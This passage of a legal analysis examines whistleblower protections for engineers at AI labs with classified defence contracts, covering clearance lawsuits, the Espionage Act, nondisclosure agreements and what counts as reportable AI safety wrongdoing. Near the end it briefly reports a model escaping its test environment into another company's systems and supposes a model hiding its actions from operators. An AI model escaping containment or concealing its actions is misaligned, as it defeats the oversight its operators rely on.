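The D.C. Circuit, which hears many of the cases against the federal government, made an exception in *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012). It held by a majority that an employee can sue over a security report that the person making it knew to be false. The plaintiff, a black FBI employee of Jamaican descent, had complained of discrimination. Colleagues then reported security concerns about him, and the FBI investigated his clearance. It could not substantiate the concerns, and he kept the clearance, but he sued over the report. The majority reasoned that such suits could "coexist" with *Egan* because they would not deter honest people from raising concerns. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, dissented because he thought the exception could not be reconciled with *Egan*.

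The exception is narrow. The employee has to prove that the person who reported her knew the report was false, and an exaggerated or spiteful report may not be enough. Rattigan had also kept his clearance, so the court did not have to undo or explain a revocation. An engineer who loses her clearance because her employer lied has suffered more than Rattigan did, but her lawsuit may be harder to win because her main loss comes from a government decision that the court cannot review.

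Other courts may not accept the exception. In April 2026, the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois and two neighbouring states, doubted that it was compatible with *Egan*. The case, *Shiba v. Mullin* (available on FindLaw), involved a man who had applied for a job at the US immigration service and said that officials had stalled his security check because he had complained of disability discrimination. The court held that *Egan* barred it from considering his claim and that *Rattigan* would not have helped him, because he was suing over a withdrawn job offer, not a false report.

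In *Shiba*, the Seventh Circuit also settled for its region that *Egan* leaves courts with jurisdiction, meaning the power to hear a case, but requires them to accept the government's clearance decision as final. The Fifth Circuit had treated *Egan* as a limit on jurisdiction in *Johnson*. The Seventh Circuit found that other courts, including the one in *Johnson*, had used the word "jurisdiction" out of habit, without analysing the point.

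The judges added that the difference has no practical effect, because a court must dismiss the claim in either case. That is true for most employees, but the difference could matter slightly in a suit against a company. Judges have to raise a lack of jurisdiction themselves, even if neither side mentions it. If *Egan* is not jurisdictional, a lab that fails to raise it in time might no longer be able to rely on it, though few defence contractors' lawyers are likely to miss it.

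### Claims under the Constitution

An employee might instead sue the government under the Constitution, arguing, for example, that officials revoked her clearance to punish speech that the First Amendment protects. A few months after *Egan*, the Supreme Court gave this approach some support in *Webster v. Doe*, a case about the CIA director's power to dismiss employees. The Court held that the statute granting that power did not stop courts from hearing constitutional claims. It wrote that leaving someone with no court to hear such a claim would raise a "serious constitutional question".

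For decades, the D.C. Circuit avoided deciding whether this reasoning extended to security clearances. It decided the question in October 2024 in *Lee v. Garland*, in an opinion by Judge Katsas (2024). The FBI had revoked the clearance of Jason Lee, a Chinese American intelligence officer, after he failed two lie-detector tests. He appealed to a Justice Department review committee, which ordered a third test. Before that test, Lee admitted that he had been a source for news articles criticising the FBI's use of lie detectors, but he refused to answer questions about what he had told the journalists. The committee upheld the revocation, partly because of that refusal, and the FBI fired him. Lee sued, alleging discrimination and retaliation for protected speech.

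The three judges unanimously dismissed all his claims. Katsas distinguished *Webster* because it concerned a power to dismiss staff that Congress had given to an official, whereas the Constitution gives the president control over secrets. He treated clearance decisions as political questions, which the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress. He also thought courts had no workable way to decide them. Lee had complained, for instance, that examiners asked about his knowledge of Chinese dialects. To find this discriminatory, a judge would have to decide whether the answers were relevant to trusting him with secrets.

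The opinion leaves two possible openings. One is a challenge to the government's methods. In an earlier case, *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg*, the same court agreed to hear employees who wanted to stop questions about drug use and mental health on clearance forms, though it ruled against them. None of those employees was asking for a clearance back. The other opening is Congress. Katsas limited his reasoning to cases where Congress has not restricted the president's power over clearances, and he wrote that Congress had not tried to.

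That last statement may not hold for whistleblowers, because section 3341(j) of Title 50 forbids officials from revoking a clearance in reprisal for a protected disclosure. Lee did not sue under that section, so the court did not need to consider it. But a ban on reprisals does not automatically give the victim a right to sue, and Katsas indicated that judges should expect a clear statement from Congress before applying a statute to clearance decisions.

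### The Zaid case

The main test of these openings is a lawsuit by Mark Zaid, a whistleblower lawyer whose clients have included the person behind the 2019 Ukraine complaint. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to strip Zaid and several other prominent people of their clearances, and Zaid sued in May.

On 23 December 2025 Judge Amir Ali of the federal district court in Washington ordered the government to restore Zaid's clearance while the case continued. Ali wrote that the case involved "retribution against a lawyer because he represented whistleblowers", as Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance* (2025) reported. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, he accepted that courts may not second-guess a prediction about national security, but found that nobody had assessed Zaid individually,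 so the court could review how the government had made the decision. He thought Zaid was likely to succeed on several constitutional claims, including retaliation for protected speech and denial of fair process.

The government appealed in January 2026. It said it would obey the order in the meantime, but left open the possibility of agencies revoking the clearance again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*.

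Three judges of the D.C. Circuit heard the appeal on 14 May, along with the government's appeals in cases brought by four law firms that Trump had targeted. Jenner & Block is one of the four, so it now has its own stake in how broadly courts apply *Egan*. A government lawyer told the judges that courts cannot review the president's decision to revoke a clearance, whatever the reason. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the lawyer said this would hold even if the reason was the person's race or religion, or that the person had refused to pay a $1 million bribe.

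Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, argued that the president had reversed the normal process by announcing a result and leaving agencies to carry it out. He said that Zaid had received no notice, investigation, interview or chance to appeal. Judge Neomi Rao seemed unconvinced. Law & Crime's *'A blank check for forbidden government retaliation'* reported that she asked what would happen if a president first cancelled the usual procedures and then made an individual decision, and that she said the substance of a revocation was not for the courts. The Clearinghouse's record, last updated on 22 July 2026, lists the case as ongoing. In August, Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, said that he would also sue to recover his clearance, according to the Associated Press's *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration to restore his* (2026).

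A victory for Zaid might not help a lab engineer much, because his best argument is that the government skipped its own procedures. An agency that wanted to punish an engineer could follow those procedures by sending her a notice, considering her reply and issuing a written decision that cites a real but minor breach. On Judge Ali's reasoning, she would then have a much weaker claim. She would benefit more if the appeals court held that judges can hear a retaliation claim even when the agency has followed the normal steps, but the court would have to explain why *Lee* doesn't bar such a claim.

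### Should judges stay out?

The case for the rule is stronger than these examples suggest. Officials who grant a clearance, unlike judges, are accountable if the person leaks. Although wrongly denying a clearance can end a career, wrongly granting one can expose a weapon system or an informant. The rule also protects people who report security concerns. A lab engineer who saw a colleague copying classified prompts onto a personal laptop might not report him if he could sue her for it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026), the Justice Department's appeal in the Zaid case relied mainly on the constitutional argument that the president alone decides who may see the nation's secrets.

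Critics answer that judges can decide whether an official or manager acted out of revenge without predicting whether someone will leak. Judges and juries decide motive in every retaliation case, including those under section 4701. In his dissent in *Egan*, White wrote that the Board already judged employees' loyalty and trustworthiness in ordinary dismissals and could inspect classified documents in private. Courts had also heard several clearance cases before 1988 without any documented harm to national security.

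The critics' argument is strongest when the employer lied. A court can find that a manager invented a security violation without judging whether the engineer is trustworthy. The argument is weaker when the report is true but selective. Suppose half the engineers on a project sometimes take unclassified notes home against the rules, and the lab reports only the one who went to the inspector general. The lab's motive looks bad, but she did break the rules. To test the lab's defence that it would have dismissed her anyway, a court might have to ask whether the department would have revoked her clearance over some notes, which is the kind of question courts may not decide under *Egan*.

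A narrower rule could solve part of the problem. Courts could accept the revocation as final but still make the company pay damages if it made a report about a whistleblower that it would not have made about anyone else. The government would keep full control over who sees its secrets, and the company would lose the incentive that *Johnson* created. Damages would be hard to set, because the engineer's largest loss, her career in classified work, would still result from the government's decision.

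### Remedies inside the government

*Egan* limits review by outsiders, but the executive branch can still correct its own decisions. An employee's best chance of getting a clearance back is therefore usually an administrative appeal.

Employees of industrial contractors can get a hearing because of *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), a Supreme Court case older than *Egan*. Greene worked for a contractor and lost his clearance because of alleged Communist associations and sympathies. The Court held that officials could not deprive a person of his profession without a hearing at which he could confront his accusers, unless the president or Congress had explicitly authorised them to. It did not decide whether the Constitution guaranteed such a hearing. White thought *Egan* was hard to reconcile with *Greene*, because the majority in *Egan* had inferred limits on the Board's review from the silence of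 Congress.

An engineer can answer the allegations against her at a hearing, but the executive order on clearances, which Katsas quotes, requires officials to resolve "any doubt" in favour of national security. She could show that her employer wanted revenge and still lose, because the official may also believe that she broke the rules.

A reprisal complaint addresses the agency's motive, since section 3341(j) and PPD-19 both forbid officials to retaliate through clearance decisions. ODNI interprets PPD-19 as letting contractor employees use its complaint process, including the external review panels. An engineer may need to file a complaint as well as appeal the clearance decision, because the appeal concerns whether she can be trusted, not why the agency acted.

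Neither remedy deals well with a case like Johnson's. If a lab invents a violation and an honest official believes it, the official has not retaliated against anyone. The engineer would have to show at the hearing that the accusation was false, and file a separate complaint under section 4701 with the department's inspector general, alleging that the lab made the accusation in reprisal. Inspectors general are part of the executive branch, so they should be freer than a judge to look at the company's report and the revocation together.

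A finding in her favour might also help her in court. The Seventh Circuit described *Egan* as a rule that makes the government's clearance decisions binding on judges. If the department restored her clearance and concluded that the lab's accusation was false, a judge could accept that conclusion without second-guessing the government, and the lab would find it harder to use the original revocation as a defence. But a clearance appeal may not pause section 4701's three-year limit for complaining about a dismissal, so she should file that complaint without waiting for the result.

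## What may an employee say to the press, the public or a lawyer?

No US whistleblower law protects an engineer who gives classified information to a journalist, even if she does so because the official channels are too slow or she fears for her clearance. Neither section 4701 nor section 3234 covers reports to the press. A government training course on the White House directive PPD-19 teaches that giving classified information to the media "does not constitute whistleblowing nor is it an act of free speech". This applies even if the information isn't marked as classified.

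Contractor staff have less protection than most civil servants when they talk to the press, even about unclassified facts. According to a law firm article, Tully Rinckey's *How Proposed Employee Nondisclosure Agreements Could Impact Federal Worker Rights*, the main whistleblower law for federal employees can protect disclosures to the press, within limits. That law may therefore protect a Defense Department accountant who gives a reporter unclassified evidence of gross waste, but section 4701 does not protect a lab engineer who does the same.

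### What the Espionage Act punishes

Prosecutors usually use the Espionage Act of 1917 to charge people who leak secrets to the press. The Act is older than the modern classification system, so its main provisions refer to information "relating to the national defense" rather than classified information. In practice the two categories overlap heavily.

Section 793(d) of Title 18 makes it a crime for people with lawful access to national defence information, such as a cleared engineer, to wilfully give it to anyone not entitled to receive it. Section 793(e) does the same for people who hold the information without authority, such as an engineer who has taken documents home, and it also covers keeping the documents. If an engineer passes on the information by word of mouth, prosecutors must also show that she had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign country.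 Section 798 covers classified information about codes and intercepted communications, which are the NSA's main business, and prosecutors don't have to prove that a disclosure could do harm. Each offence carries up to ten years in prison.

Samuel Morison, a Navy intelligence analyst who sold satellite photographs to a British magazine, argued that Congress meant the Espionage Act for spies, not for people who talk to the press. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 1988 and upheld his conviction.

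The Act has no public-interest defence, so a jury cannot acquit an engineer on the ground that she exposed a crime or that the public benefited. Prosecutors must show that she acted wilfully, which generally means she knew her conduct was unlawful. Judges have usually kept evidence of good motives from juries. Canada's secrecy law has a limited public-interest defence, generally for people who tried official channels first.

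The argument against such a defence is that an employee sees only part of a programme and may not know what a disclosure would put at risk. That is true of a lab engineer whose need-to-know is limited to her own project. But this is a stronger reason to punish careless leaks than to keep a jury from hearing that the programme was illegal.

### Snowden, Winner and Hale

The best-known recent prosecutions include three employees of intelligence contractors. In 2013 Edward Snowden gave journalists a large collection of NSA documents, including a secret court order for the phone records of millions of Verizon customers. Prosecutors charged him with theft of government property and with offences under sections 793(d) and 798. Russia gave him asylum and later citizenship, and he has not stood trial. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the phone records programme,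 and Congress ended it soon afterwards, but neither the ruling nor the programme's end would give him a defence to the charges.

Reality Winner worked for Pluribus International, an NSA contractor in Georgia. In May 2017 she printed a top-secret report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems and mailed it to The Intercept. She pleaded guilty to one count under section 793(e), and a judge sentenced her to 63 months in prison. At the time, prosecutors called this the longest federal sentence for a leak to the media.

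Daniel Hale worked for the contractor Leidos at the NGA, the agency that analyses satellite imagery and maps. He gave a reporter documents about US drone strikes. According to one, nearly nine in ten people killed in airstrikes during five months of an operation in Afghanistan were not the intended targets. Hale also pleaded guilty to one count. He explained his motives in a letter to the judge, who sentenced him in July 2021 to 45 months in prison. A leaker's motives can affect the sentence, even though they are no defence to the charge.

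Snowden argued that he had no safe alternative because whistleblower laws did not protect contractor employees. He was largely right about job protection, because Congress did not bar intelligence contractors from firing whistleblowers until after all three had leaked.

Snowden's critics reply that he had a lawful channel even if he lacked job protection. The ICWPA procedure was already open to contractor employees, and he did not use it. Snowden said he had raised his worries with colleagues and supervisors. The NSA said it had found only one relevant email, in which he asked about legal authorities.

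Snowden's defenders answer that the committees already knew about the phone records programme and had let it continue, so a complaint to them might have achieved nothing. That is a serious point about the programme, but it doesn't explain why he took so many other documents. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that most of what he took concerned military and intelligence matters unrelated to Americans' privacy. An engineer at an AI lab today would have a weaker argument than Snowden's, because section 3234 now bans that kind of reprisal.

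### Criticising a contract in public

Lab employees can lawfully criticise their company's military work as long as they reveal nothing classified. The open letters and the resignation over OpenAI's agreement stayed within this limit because they were about published terms and possible uses. An engineer can say she is leaving because her company should not have accepted "any lawful use", but if she says she is leaving because of what the model did during a particular operation, she has probably disclosed classified information, even if she gives no details.

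An engineer who commits no crime can still lose her job, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with Israel, saying they had disrupted its offices. California, where most of the labs are based, bars employers from controlling their workers' political activities, but it is unclear how far this protects a protest against the employer's own contract.

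The industrial security rules require a company to get a government review before it publicly releases information about a classified contract, even if that information is unclassified. This duty falls on the company, which has a reason to impose the same restriction on its staff. An engineer who publishes an unclassified test result might therefore violate her employment terms without violating the Espionage Act.

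### When the speaker cannot tell what is secret

Suppose an engineer working on a classified network notices that a model reports nonexistent vehicles in blurred satellite images. At home she finds the same fault in the public version. The fault may not be secret, but a post explaining where she first saw it could reveal that the military uses the model on such images. Individually harmless facts can also become classified when combined. The engineer may be unable to judge this because she doesn't know what an adversary already knows.

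A leak does not make information unclassified. If a newspaper reports that the NSA uses a lab's model, an employee of that lab may still not be allowed to confirm it. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026), people who sign the agency's agreements may not confirm or deny public information about the agency without prior approval.

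The usual safeguard is prepublication review, in which an agency checks a text for secrets before its author publishes it. The NSA defines this as a lifetime duty covering anything about its protected information that a person intends to make public. That could include a blog post or a resignation statement as well as a book. Under the standard agreement for the most sensitive intelligence material, reviewers have 30 working days to respond, so an engineer who wants to comment on a contract in that week's news may not get an answer in time.

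Skipping prepublication review can be expensive even if the text contains no secrets. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not allege that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits. A federal court later applied the same principle to Snowden's memoir and speeches and entered a judgment of more than $5 million against him.

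Prepublication review protects the author as well as the government, because an engineer who publishes an approved text has good evidence that she did not wilfully reveal a secret. But the reviewers may work for the agency she is criticising. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, and people with access to the information can formally challenge its classification. They must still treat it as classified while the challenge is pending.

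### What a cleared employee may have signed

Everyone who receives a clearance signs Standard Form 312 (SF-312), the government's basic nondisclosure agreement. Contractor staff sign the same form as civil servants, and because their agreement is with the United States, it still applies if they change employers. It covers classified information even when that information is unmarked or spoken. A signer who is unsure whether something is classified must ask an authorised official before disclosing it to anyone without access.

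An engineer on intelligence work may also sign Form 4414, which covers "sensitive compartmented information", mainly information about intelligence sources and methods. Individual programmes have their own agreements. Her lab will have asked her to sign a separate confidentiality agreement to protect its trade secrets, and it may offer another when she leaves.

The rules on preserving whistleblower rights depend on who wrote the agreement and who signs it.

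| Agreement | What it must preserve | Does the rule reach lab staff? |
|---|---|---|
| SF-312 and Form 4414 | A standard statement of whistleblower rights, including reports to Congress and inspectors general | Yes, because contractor staff sign the same forms |
| An agency's own agreement for government employees | The same statement | Only if the agency also gives it to contractor staff |
| An intelligence agreement written for people outside government | Disclosures to Congress or authorised officials that are essential to reporting a substantial violation of law | Yes |
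| The lab's own agreement | Lawful reports of waste, fraud or abuse to designated federal investigators | Yes, if the lab has a contract containing the required clause |

The rules for government forms come from a spending law that Congress renews almost every year. The law bars agencies from spending money to enforce an agreement that lacks the required statement. The minimum statement required for people outside government covers less than their actual rights. An engineer who reads only that her agreement allows reports of a "substantial violation of law" might not realise that section 3234 also protects a report about a danger to public safety.

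The main rule on company agreements is FAR 52.203-19, a clause in federal contracts. According to the National Law Review, it took effect on 19 January 2017 and forbids contractors to make employees or subcontractors sign internal agreements that restrict lawful reports of waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators. Contractors must also tell current staff that any such restrictions in older agreements no longer apply. A companion provision, FAR 52.203-18, requires companies to confirm their compliance when they bid. The Defense Department's purchasing rules require its contracting officers to use both (*Section 203.909-3 Solicitation provision and contract clause*).

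A post on LexBlog argues that the clause's broad definition could cover employment contracts and severance agreements with non-disparagement terms. In 2024 OpenAI abandoned exit agreements of this kind, under which departing staff could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Under the clause, a lab with a federal contract could not use such an agreement to stop a former engineer from reporting fraud to an inspector general, but it might still use one to stop her from criticising the company to a newspaper.

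The clause protects only reports to investigators, so an engineer who wants to approach a member of Congress has to rely on section 4701. It also leaves SF-312, Form 4414 and other federal secrecy forms in force. A lab that has only "other transaction" agreements may never have accepted the clause.

### The NSA's missing language

The NSA's inspector general published a report on the agency's nondisclosure agreements on 18 August 2026, after an inquiry from Senator Chuck Grassley. The agency could not produce a list of the agreements it had written, so investigators searched its files and found five. The Security Agreement that new employees sign had some whistleblower language but not the current required statement, and the other four had no whistleblower language. Five more documents implied a duty of secrecy but were not labeled as nondisclosure agreements, and they also lacked the required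 statement. SF-312 and Form 4414, which come from outside the NSA, had the correct wording.

Some of the deficient agreements affected few people, such as those for test proctors and for members of an advisory board that was no longer active. The more serious problem for a lab engineer is the electronic form that people acknowledge when they gain access to a restricted programme, which the engineer might do for each new project. Individual offices write these forms from a template, and the NSA Office of the Inspector General found that the template left out the whistleblower statement.

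Wagner described a failure to educate workers, and that failure is in the agreements. The NSA also requires its employees to take whistleblower training every year, so many of them should learn about their rights there. NSA managers accepted all three of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to correct every existing agreement.

The evaluation covers contractor staff only indirectly. Investigators excluded agreements written solely for people who are not NSA employees, so nobody outside the agency knows whether those agreements meet even the lower standard. The report warns, however, that the findings may affect other "affiliates", the NSA's term for everyone who works with it. A lab engineer who signs the same form as an NSA employee would have the same gap in her agreement.

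### The proposed government-wide agreement

The Trump administration wants to give agencies the option of using a standard nondisclosure agreement that covers more than classified information. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for the civil service, requested comments on a draft in May. According to OPM's *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026), the form would cover non-public information about internal operations, personnel, procurement and similar matters. FedManager's *House Democrats Move to Block Federal Worker NDA Restrictions* adds that the agreement would bind employees for five years after they left and require them to report other people's disclosures.

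OPM argues that the form would only record duties employees already have, and that it expressly preserves whistleblower rights. It cites damaging leaks, including a leak to two newspapers about the US raid on Venezuela before it took place. Protect Democracy (2026) and other groups replied that terms such as "sensitive" and "pre-decisional" are too vague for employees to know what they may say. The critics' argument is stronger. OPM's definition covers only material that "should not be disclosed under applicable law", but an employee would have to work out what that law forbids before speaking, and a cautious one would probably stay silent.

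OPM has been inconsistent about whether its proposal covers contractors. Its formal notice describes a form for federal employees, but its press release refers to "covered employees and contractors". Lawyers at the firm Bradley, in the National Law Review's *Governmentwide NDAs Proposed for Federal Employees* (2026), read the proposal as formally excluding contractor staff. But they expect that agencies may ask those who work inside government offices to sign something similar, and say that some agencies already do so informally. Engineers whom a lab places with military commands would be likely to be asked.

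The form could affect an engineer who never signs it. A department official who had signed it might have to report her after learning that she had shared internal procurement papers with a reporter.

The Office of Personnel Management's proposal to make federal employees sign nondisclosure agreements had drawn about 30,000 comments and was not yet final in mid-November. Two House Democrats had just introduced a bill that would effectively block it, according to Government Executive's *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge on Capitol Hill* (2026).

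An earlier bill, the Federal Worker Protection Act (H.R. 10198), was introduced on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *Federal Worker Protection Act*. It would put a statement of whistleblower rights beside every signature line in an agency's nondisclosure agreements. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles most federal employees' whistleblower complaints, would have 60 days to review each template and would publish those in use. An inspector general would also have to certify each proposed agreement, FedManager reports. Government Executive's *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* identifies a new right to sue in federal district court as the biggest change.

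According to both accounts, the bill's rights belong to federal employees, so a lab engineer would gain little directly. She might benefit from better wording if an agency gave her the same form it gives its own staff. The bill was still in committee when last reported, and it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the present Congress ends in early January.

### Getting advice from a lawyer without a clearance

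An engineer who is unsure what she may disclose needs a lawyer, but she may not be free to tell one everything that happened. Legal privilege keeps their conversation confidential but doesn't authorise the lawyer to receive classified information. Under SF-312, the lawyer needs a clearance and a need to know, just as a colleague would. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets her disclose her lab's trade secrets to a lawyer in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't cover classified information.

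The lab may employ lawyers with clearances, but they represent the company. Under section 4701, an employee could properly make her report to a company lawyer who is responsible for investigating misconduct. That lawyer could not advise her on whether to sue the company, and he might have to tell management what she said.

An employee can get useful help from an uncleared lawyer by leaving out the classified facts. She can usually explain what kind of customer she works for, though even the customer's name may be secret. She can also usually say whether her concern involves false invoices or unlawful conduct, whom she has told and when the company acted against her. The lawyer can then work out which statute probably applies and when the deadlines fall, and can ask an inspector general's office how to deliver the classified part. But without knowing what happened, the lawyer will find it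 hard to advise on whether her report meets the legal definition of wrongdoing.

If the lawyer has to see the secret material, the agency that controls it must approve access, and that may be the agency the engineer is complaining about. Courts are reluctant to intervene. In *Stillman v. CIA* (2003), a retired nuclear weapons scientist challenged the censorship of his book, and a trial judge held that his lawyer was entitled to see the disputed passages. The D.C. Circuit reversed the decision, ruling that the judge should first have tried to settle the classification dispute without the lawyer's help.

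Courts have established procedures for getting defence lawyers cleared in criminal cases, so an engineer on trial for leaking classified information may be able to discuss it with her lawyer more freely than one who is trying to report it lawfully. Delays in clearing a whistleblower's lawyer matter most after an intelligence agency rejects her reprisal complaint. She then has only 60 days to request an external review, and the agency has no duty to clear her lawyer in that time.

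Few lawyers have both a clearance and experience with whistleblowers, so the government's attempt to revoke Mark Zaid's clearance affects people besides him. An engineer who hires a cleared lawyer has to consider that the government could take away that lawyer's access during her case.

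## Do concerns about AI safety count as reportable wrongdoing?

Neither section 4701 nor section 3234 mentions AI, so an engineer who thinks a model is unsafe has to fit her concern into one of the statutes' existing categories. Fraud by a lab easily qualifies as a violation of law. A reckless but lawful use of a model may fit only the category for "substantial and specific" dangers to the public, so whether it is reportable largely depends on how courts read those words.

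### What makes a danger "substantial and specific"?

Most of the guidance comes from cases about federal employees, whose whistleblower law uses nearly the same categories of wrongdoing as section 4701. Courts can follow those cases when interpreting section 4701 but don't have to.

The leading case began in 2003, when Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post that staffing cuts had made a parkway near the capital more dangerous. Her agency fired her. The Merit Systems Protection Board ruled that she had only disagreed with a policy on which reasonable people could differ. In 2008 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews most of the Board's decisions, held that the Board had applied the wrong test for a report of danger. The Board should have asked how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Harm that could occur only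 in speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify.

The case returned to the Federal Circuit (2010), which ruled for Chambers. As *Court backs prominent whistleblower* explains, her warning about accidents was a protected disclosure, so her agency could not discipline her for it. (Section 4701 would not have protected her newspaper interview.)

Chambers could name a road, a shortage of officers and accidents that had already happened. An AI engineer needs similar detail. A warning that advanced AI might one day escape human control would probably not qualify. The engineer would have a much better chance if she reported that the model now in use mistakes ambulances for troop carriers in a third of night-time images, and that military officers are choosing targets from those images this month.

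In a later decision available on FindLaw, the Federal Circuit explained that criticism of a lawful policy decision is unprotected unless the employee reasonably believes it reveals a legal violation or a substantial and specific danger. A commander may lawfully decide to accept a model that makes some mistakes, so the engineer's report should describe what the mistakes will do to people, not argue that the commander chose badly.

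Section 4701 doesn't define the "public" whose safety counts. Targeting errors mostly endanger foreign civilians and soldiers, and a company could argue that Congress meant people in the United States. The text doesn't impose that limit, but an engineer can avoid depending on this point by also reporting a targeting flaw as mismanagement of the contract.

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that existing law fails people who warn of AI risks that are not yet illegal. They describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and told the government.

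Staff of defence contractors are better protected than private employees in general. Section 4701 covers reports of danger and does not explicitly require that the danger come from a defence contract. If OpenAI counts as a contractor, its employee could have taken the warning to an inspector general. She would still have needed evidence that an escape was likely, which would have been harder to find before the first escape.

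### From falsified tests to removed safeguards

Falsified test results are the easiest safety concern to classify as reportable wrongdoing, because knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency is a crime, whatever type of agreement the company has signed. It can be hard to tell whether a result is false or only presented favorably. Suppose a lab runs a test ten times and reports the best score. If it calls that score typical, it has misled the department, but if it explains what it did, the engineer has a complaint about poor science, which is probably not reportable. She should compare the lab's report with what the agreement required it to measure.

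An unreliable model used for targeting is a harder case. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, systems such as Claude and ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets, and the US strike on the Iranian girls' school reportedly resulted from outdated data. An engineer who knew beforehand that a system was using old target records could have described a likely, imminent and grave harm. A complaint that "the model makes things up" would be too general, because every current model sometimes does and an officer may check its answers.

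She could also call it gross mismanagement or gross waste. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees* (2010) explains the tests that apply to civil servants. Mismanagement is gross if it creates a substantial risk of significant harm to the agency's ability to do its job, and the criticism must be more than debatable. Waste is gross if the spending is far out of proportion to the expected benefit. An ordinary disappointing prototype meets neither test, because prototypes are built to find out whether something works. Continuing to pay for a model after it has repeatedly failed might meet one of them.

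The president's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, NSPM-11, may help her because it requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". Officials who knowingly keep using a model that fails this standard would find it harder to argue that reasonable people could disagree about their decision.

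Whistleblower laws cover what people and organisations do, so a model that conceals its actions from its operators has only a product fault. The lab commits wrongdoing if it discovers the fault and tells the department that it found nothing. If the lab stays silent, the engineer has to identify a duty that required it to disclose the fault. The July 2025 agreements, which provide for briefings on model performance and forecasts of risk, might create such a duty, but the public copies are too heavily redacted to be sure. Without one, she has to rely on the danger category.

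Safety evaluators face an extra risk because reporting problems is part of their job. When the Merit Systems Protection Board wrote its 2010 report, federal employees could lose protection if they reported a problem through normal channels as part of their regular duties. Congress later relaxed that rule for them, and a clause in section 3234 rules it out for intelligence contractors. Section 4701 has no equivalent clause, so a lab could argue that an evaluator who recorded a model's failures in a routine test report was doing her job rather than blowing the whistle. That argument would be much weaker if she sent a separate report to an inspector general.

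Removing safeguards is often legal. Google has reportedly agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, and an engineer who objects to such a request has a disagreement with her employer. She has something to report if the lab falsely claims that a filter is still working or changes a deployed model without telling the department. She might also have a case if removing a filter creates a concrete danger, for instance by giving detailed help with making a nerve agent to thousands of users who don't need it.

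### When a use breaks only the lab's own policy

Surveillance of Americans is the clearest example of what "any lawful use" terms change. Suppose a lab's published policy bars customers from building profiles of Americans from purchased location data, and a military office builds such profiles.

If a statute or a department rule forbids the practice, an engineer can report a violation of law. If the law allows it but the contract includes the lab's policy, she may still be able to argue that an official who arbitrarily ignores the contract is committing an "abuse of authority". But if the contract allows any lawful use, the office has broken neither the law nor its agreement. It has only done something that the lab tells other customers not to do. In that case, unless the profiling creates a substantial and specific danger, the law does not recognise it as wrongdoing, and section 4701 would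 not stop the lab from firing the engineer for reporting it.

There is a reasonable case for this result. Elected officials make the law, and Congress never meant to turn usage policies, which a company can change whenever it likes, into public duties. But the law may be years behind the technology, and an engineer who sees the gap has no protected way to point it out.

The government's rules are changing too. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the January order on "any lawful use" implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. NSPM-11 then cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on national security AI and its guidance, which had listed forbidden uses. It ordered a replacement policy and a classified annex within 90 days. An engineer who wants to report an event therefore needs to know which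 rules applied when it happened, and some of those rules may be classified.

NSPM-11 bars military and intelligence agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. The word "unauthorized" might cover a search that broke an internal rule but no statute. It is uncertain whether the memorandum is itself a "law, rule, or regulation", so an engineer should name the underlying rule if she can.

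The memorandum also gives labs a reason to keep quiet. It requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this requirement as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A manager who receives an engineer's objection may worry that passing it on will make the lab look like one of these companies.

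### Is Directive 3000.09 a "rule"?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Operators and commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

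Directive 3000.09 is neither a statute nor a published regulation, so a breach is reportable as a violation only if the directive counts as a "rule". It probably does, because the Merit Systems Protection Board read that word to include an agency's internal standards in *Rusin v. Department of the Treasury* (2002), and the directive gives binding instructions to Defense Department staff. The engineer needs only a reasonable belief that she is reporting a violation. It is hard to call that belief unreasonable, though a company might argue that the directive is internal policy that officials can waive or rewrite.

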